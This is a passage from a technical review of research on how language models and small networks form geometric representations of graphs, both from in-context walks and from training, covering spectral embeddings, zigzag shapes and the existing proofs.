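Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring, both with the same 16 words. The two shapes appeared in perpendicular planes of the model's representations, and the paper argues that copying would have produced a single blend. That doesn't follow if the two graphs arrange the words in unrelated ways, because their smoothest patterns are then nearly perpendicular anyway, and averaging over both kinds of neighbour can strengthen both sets of patterns.

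They also took the last position's vector from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt. In late layers, this switched the model's preference almost completely from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But a late vector may already contain an answer that the model copied from the grid prompt. Adding a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring vectors, produced 45% of the change and is stronger evidence that the model represents the graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together.

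Copying can't solve a task such as naming the word two steps away in a given direction. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on such a task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. After the walk, the prompt included examples of the rule and one more for the model to complete. The models' vectors matched the grid, but accuracy reached only about 40% on the 4 × 4 grid and was usually lower on larger graphs. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

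Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and its own arrangement of words, and accuracy rose in nine models. The energy hardly changed, and neither did a linear probe's accuracy in recovering the graph. But the graph moved to nearly perpendicular directions, and removing it did more damage than before. So the shape alone doesn't determine whether later layers can use the graph.

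### A graph stored in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues study counts from training. In their main graph, many separate paths of equal length branch out from a central point. Networks trained from scratch learned every edge in both directions from examples in which they were given one point and had to predict a neighbour. In other examples, they were given the end of a path and had to produce the whole path, starting from the centre.

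The hard part is choosing the right branch at the first step. A network that had stored only a list of edges would have to trace the path back from its end, up to ten steps, before giving its first answer. Nevertheless, transformers and Mamba models trained only on that first step for 75% of the paths could predict it for the others. Accuracy reached 100% on some graphs, which had as many as 50,000 points. In the token embeddings, the last point of each path had a vector close to that of the first point after the centre, which suggests that the network only had to pick the branch whose first point was most similar to the end point.

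The same pattern appeared when the networks learned nothing but the edges. This is surprising because a lookup table would work equally well. In the six-word ring, such a table could give every word its own direction and store the adjacency matrix in a middle layer. The score for apple would be high for bird and sun and equally low for car and egg. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four reasons why training might prefer a geometry:

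| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Path-finding examples reward it | It also appears when the network learns only edges |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | The same small networks learn one if their embeddings are frozen |
| Gradient descent finds a lookup table more slowly | On a small graph it takes about 2 steps, and the geometry about 100 |
| The geometry is a more compact description | For graphs with few edges, a lookup table is at most twice as complex |

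The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, so an explicit penalty on large weights isn't necessary.

### Leading eigenvectors and zigzags

To find where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the middle layers. The remaining model has one vector per point and scores two points by the inner product of their vectors. After training on edges with cross-entropy, its vectors followed the leading eigenvectors of A − D, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of neighbour counts. In the six-word ring, every word has two neighbours, so the leading eigenvectors after the constant one are the two that form the hexagon. In their experiments, the vectors for a ring ended up in two dimensions, even though the model had 100 dimensions available, more than the number of points.

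Transformers formed similar but less regular shapes, some of which zigzagged, with neighbours far apart and points two steps away close together. The zigzag helps the model avoid predicting that a word follows itself. In the six-word ring, rebuilding the adjacency matrix from only the constant wave and the hexagon gives apple a score of 0.67 with itself and 0.50 with bird, so the model would predict "apple apple", which never occurs. Adding the alternating wave, whose eigenvalue is −2, changes these scores to 0.33 and 0.83. To represent that negative eigenvalue, a model needs separate input and output vectors, as in word2vec, or layers between input and output. Adding pairs of each word with itself to the training data usually removed the zigzag.

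The same reasoning helps explain the near-zero correlations that *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* reported for rings and chains of 60 points each. The edges ran in one direction only, so on the ring the next point was one step away and the previous point was 59 steps away. Even a perfect circle would therefore have given a correlation of zero. The chain is a fairer test, but a table of its one-way steps has equal singular values apart from a single zero, so factorizing it gives no reason to expect a slow wave to dominate.

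The correlation was much higher, at 0.63, for a graph with two-way edges and some random long-range links. The study attributes this to the graph's asymmetry rather than its two-way edges, and cites a further experiment in which every graph had two-way edges. On a chain or an even-numbered ring, though, a zigzag could still prevent a comparison of distances from revealing the order.

### Where the proofs stop

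Both kinds of experiment show that a deep network can form a global shape from neighbour counts alone, and that the shape follows the leading eigenvectors of a table, as it does in word2vec. For shapes learned from a prompt, Yang and colleagues prove the step from attention to geometry, under their condition on MLPs, but they don't prove that training produces heads with the required attention. Those heads come from the training text, so a full derivation would have to start with that text and cover the later stage of training in which induction heads form.

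For graphs stored in the weights, there is no proof yet that gradient descent produces graph-shaped representations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues have only a partial argument for why their model without middle layers keeps a few leading eigenvectors, and they do not explain why a deeper network would replace a lookup table that already fits the data.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a related task has a geometric solution, in which a one-layer transformer stores R facts about each of N people in vectors whose dimension grows only as R log N. Each person's vector encodes all the facts about that person, and the MLP selects the one needed to answer the question. In their experiments, gradient descent found solutions of this kind, and a frozen MLP worked with entirely new facts once the people had suitable new vectors. But they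 prove only that such weights exist, and because the facts are random, the result gives no reason to expect the vectors to form a ring or a grid.
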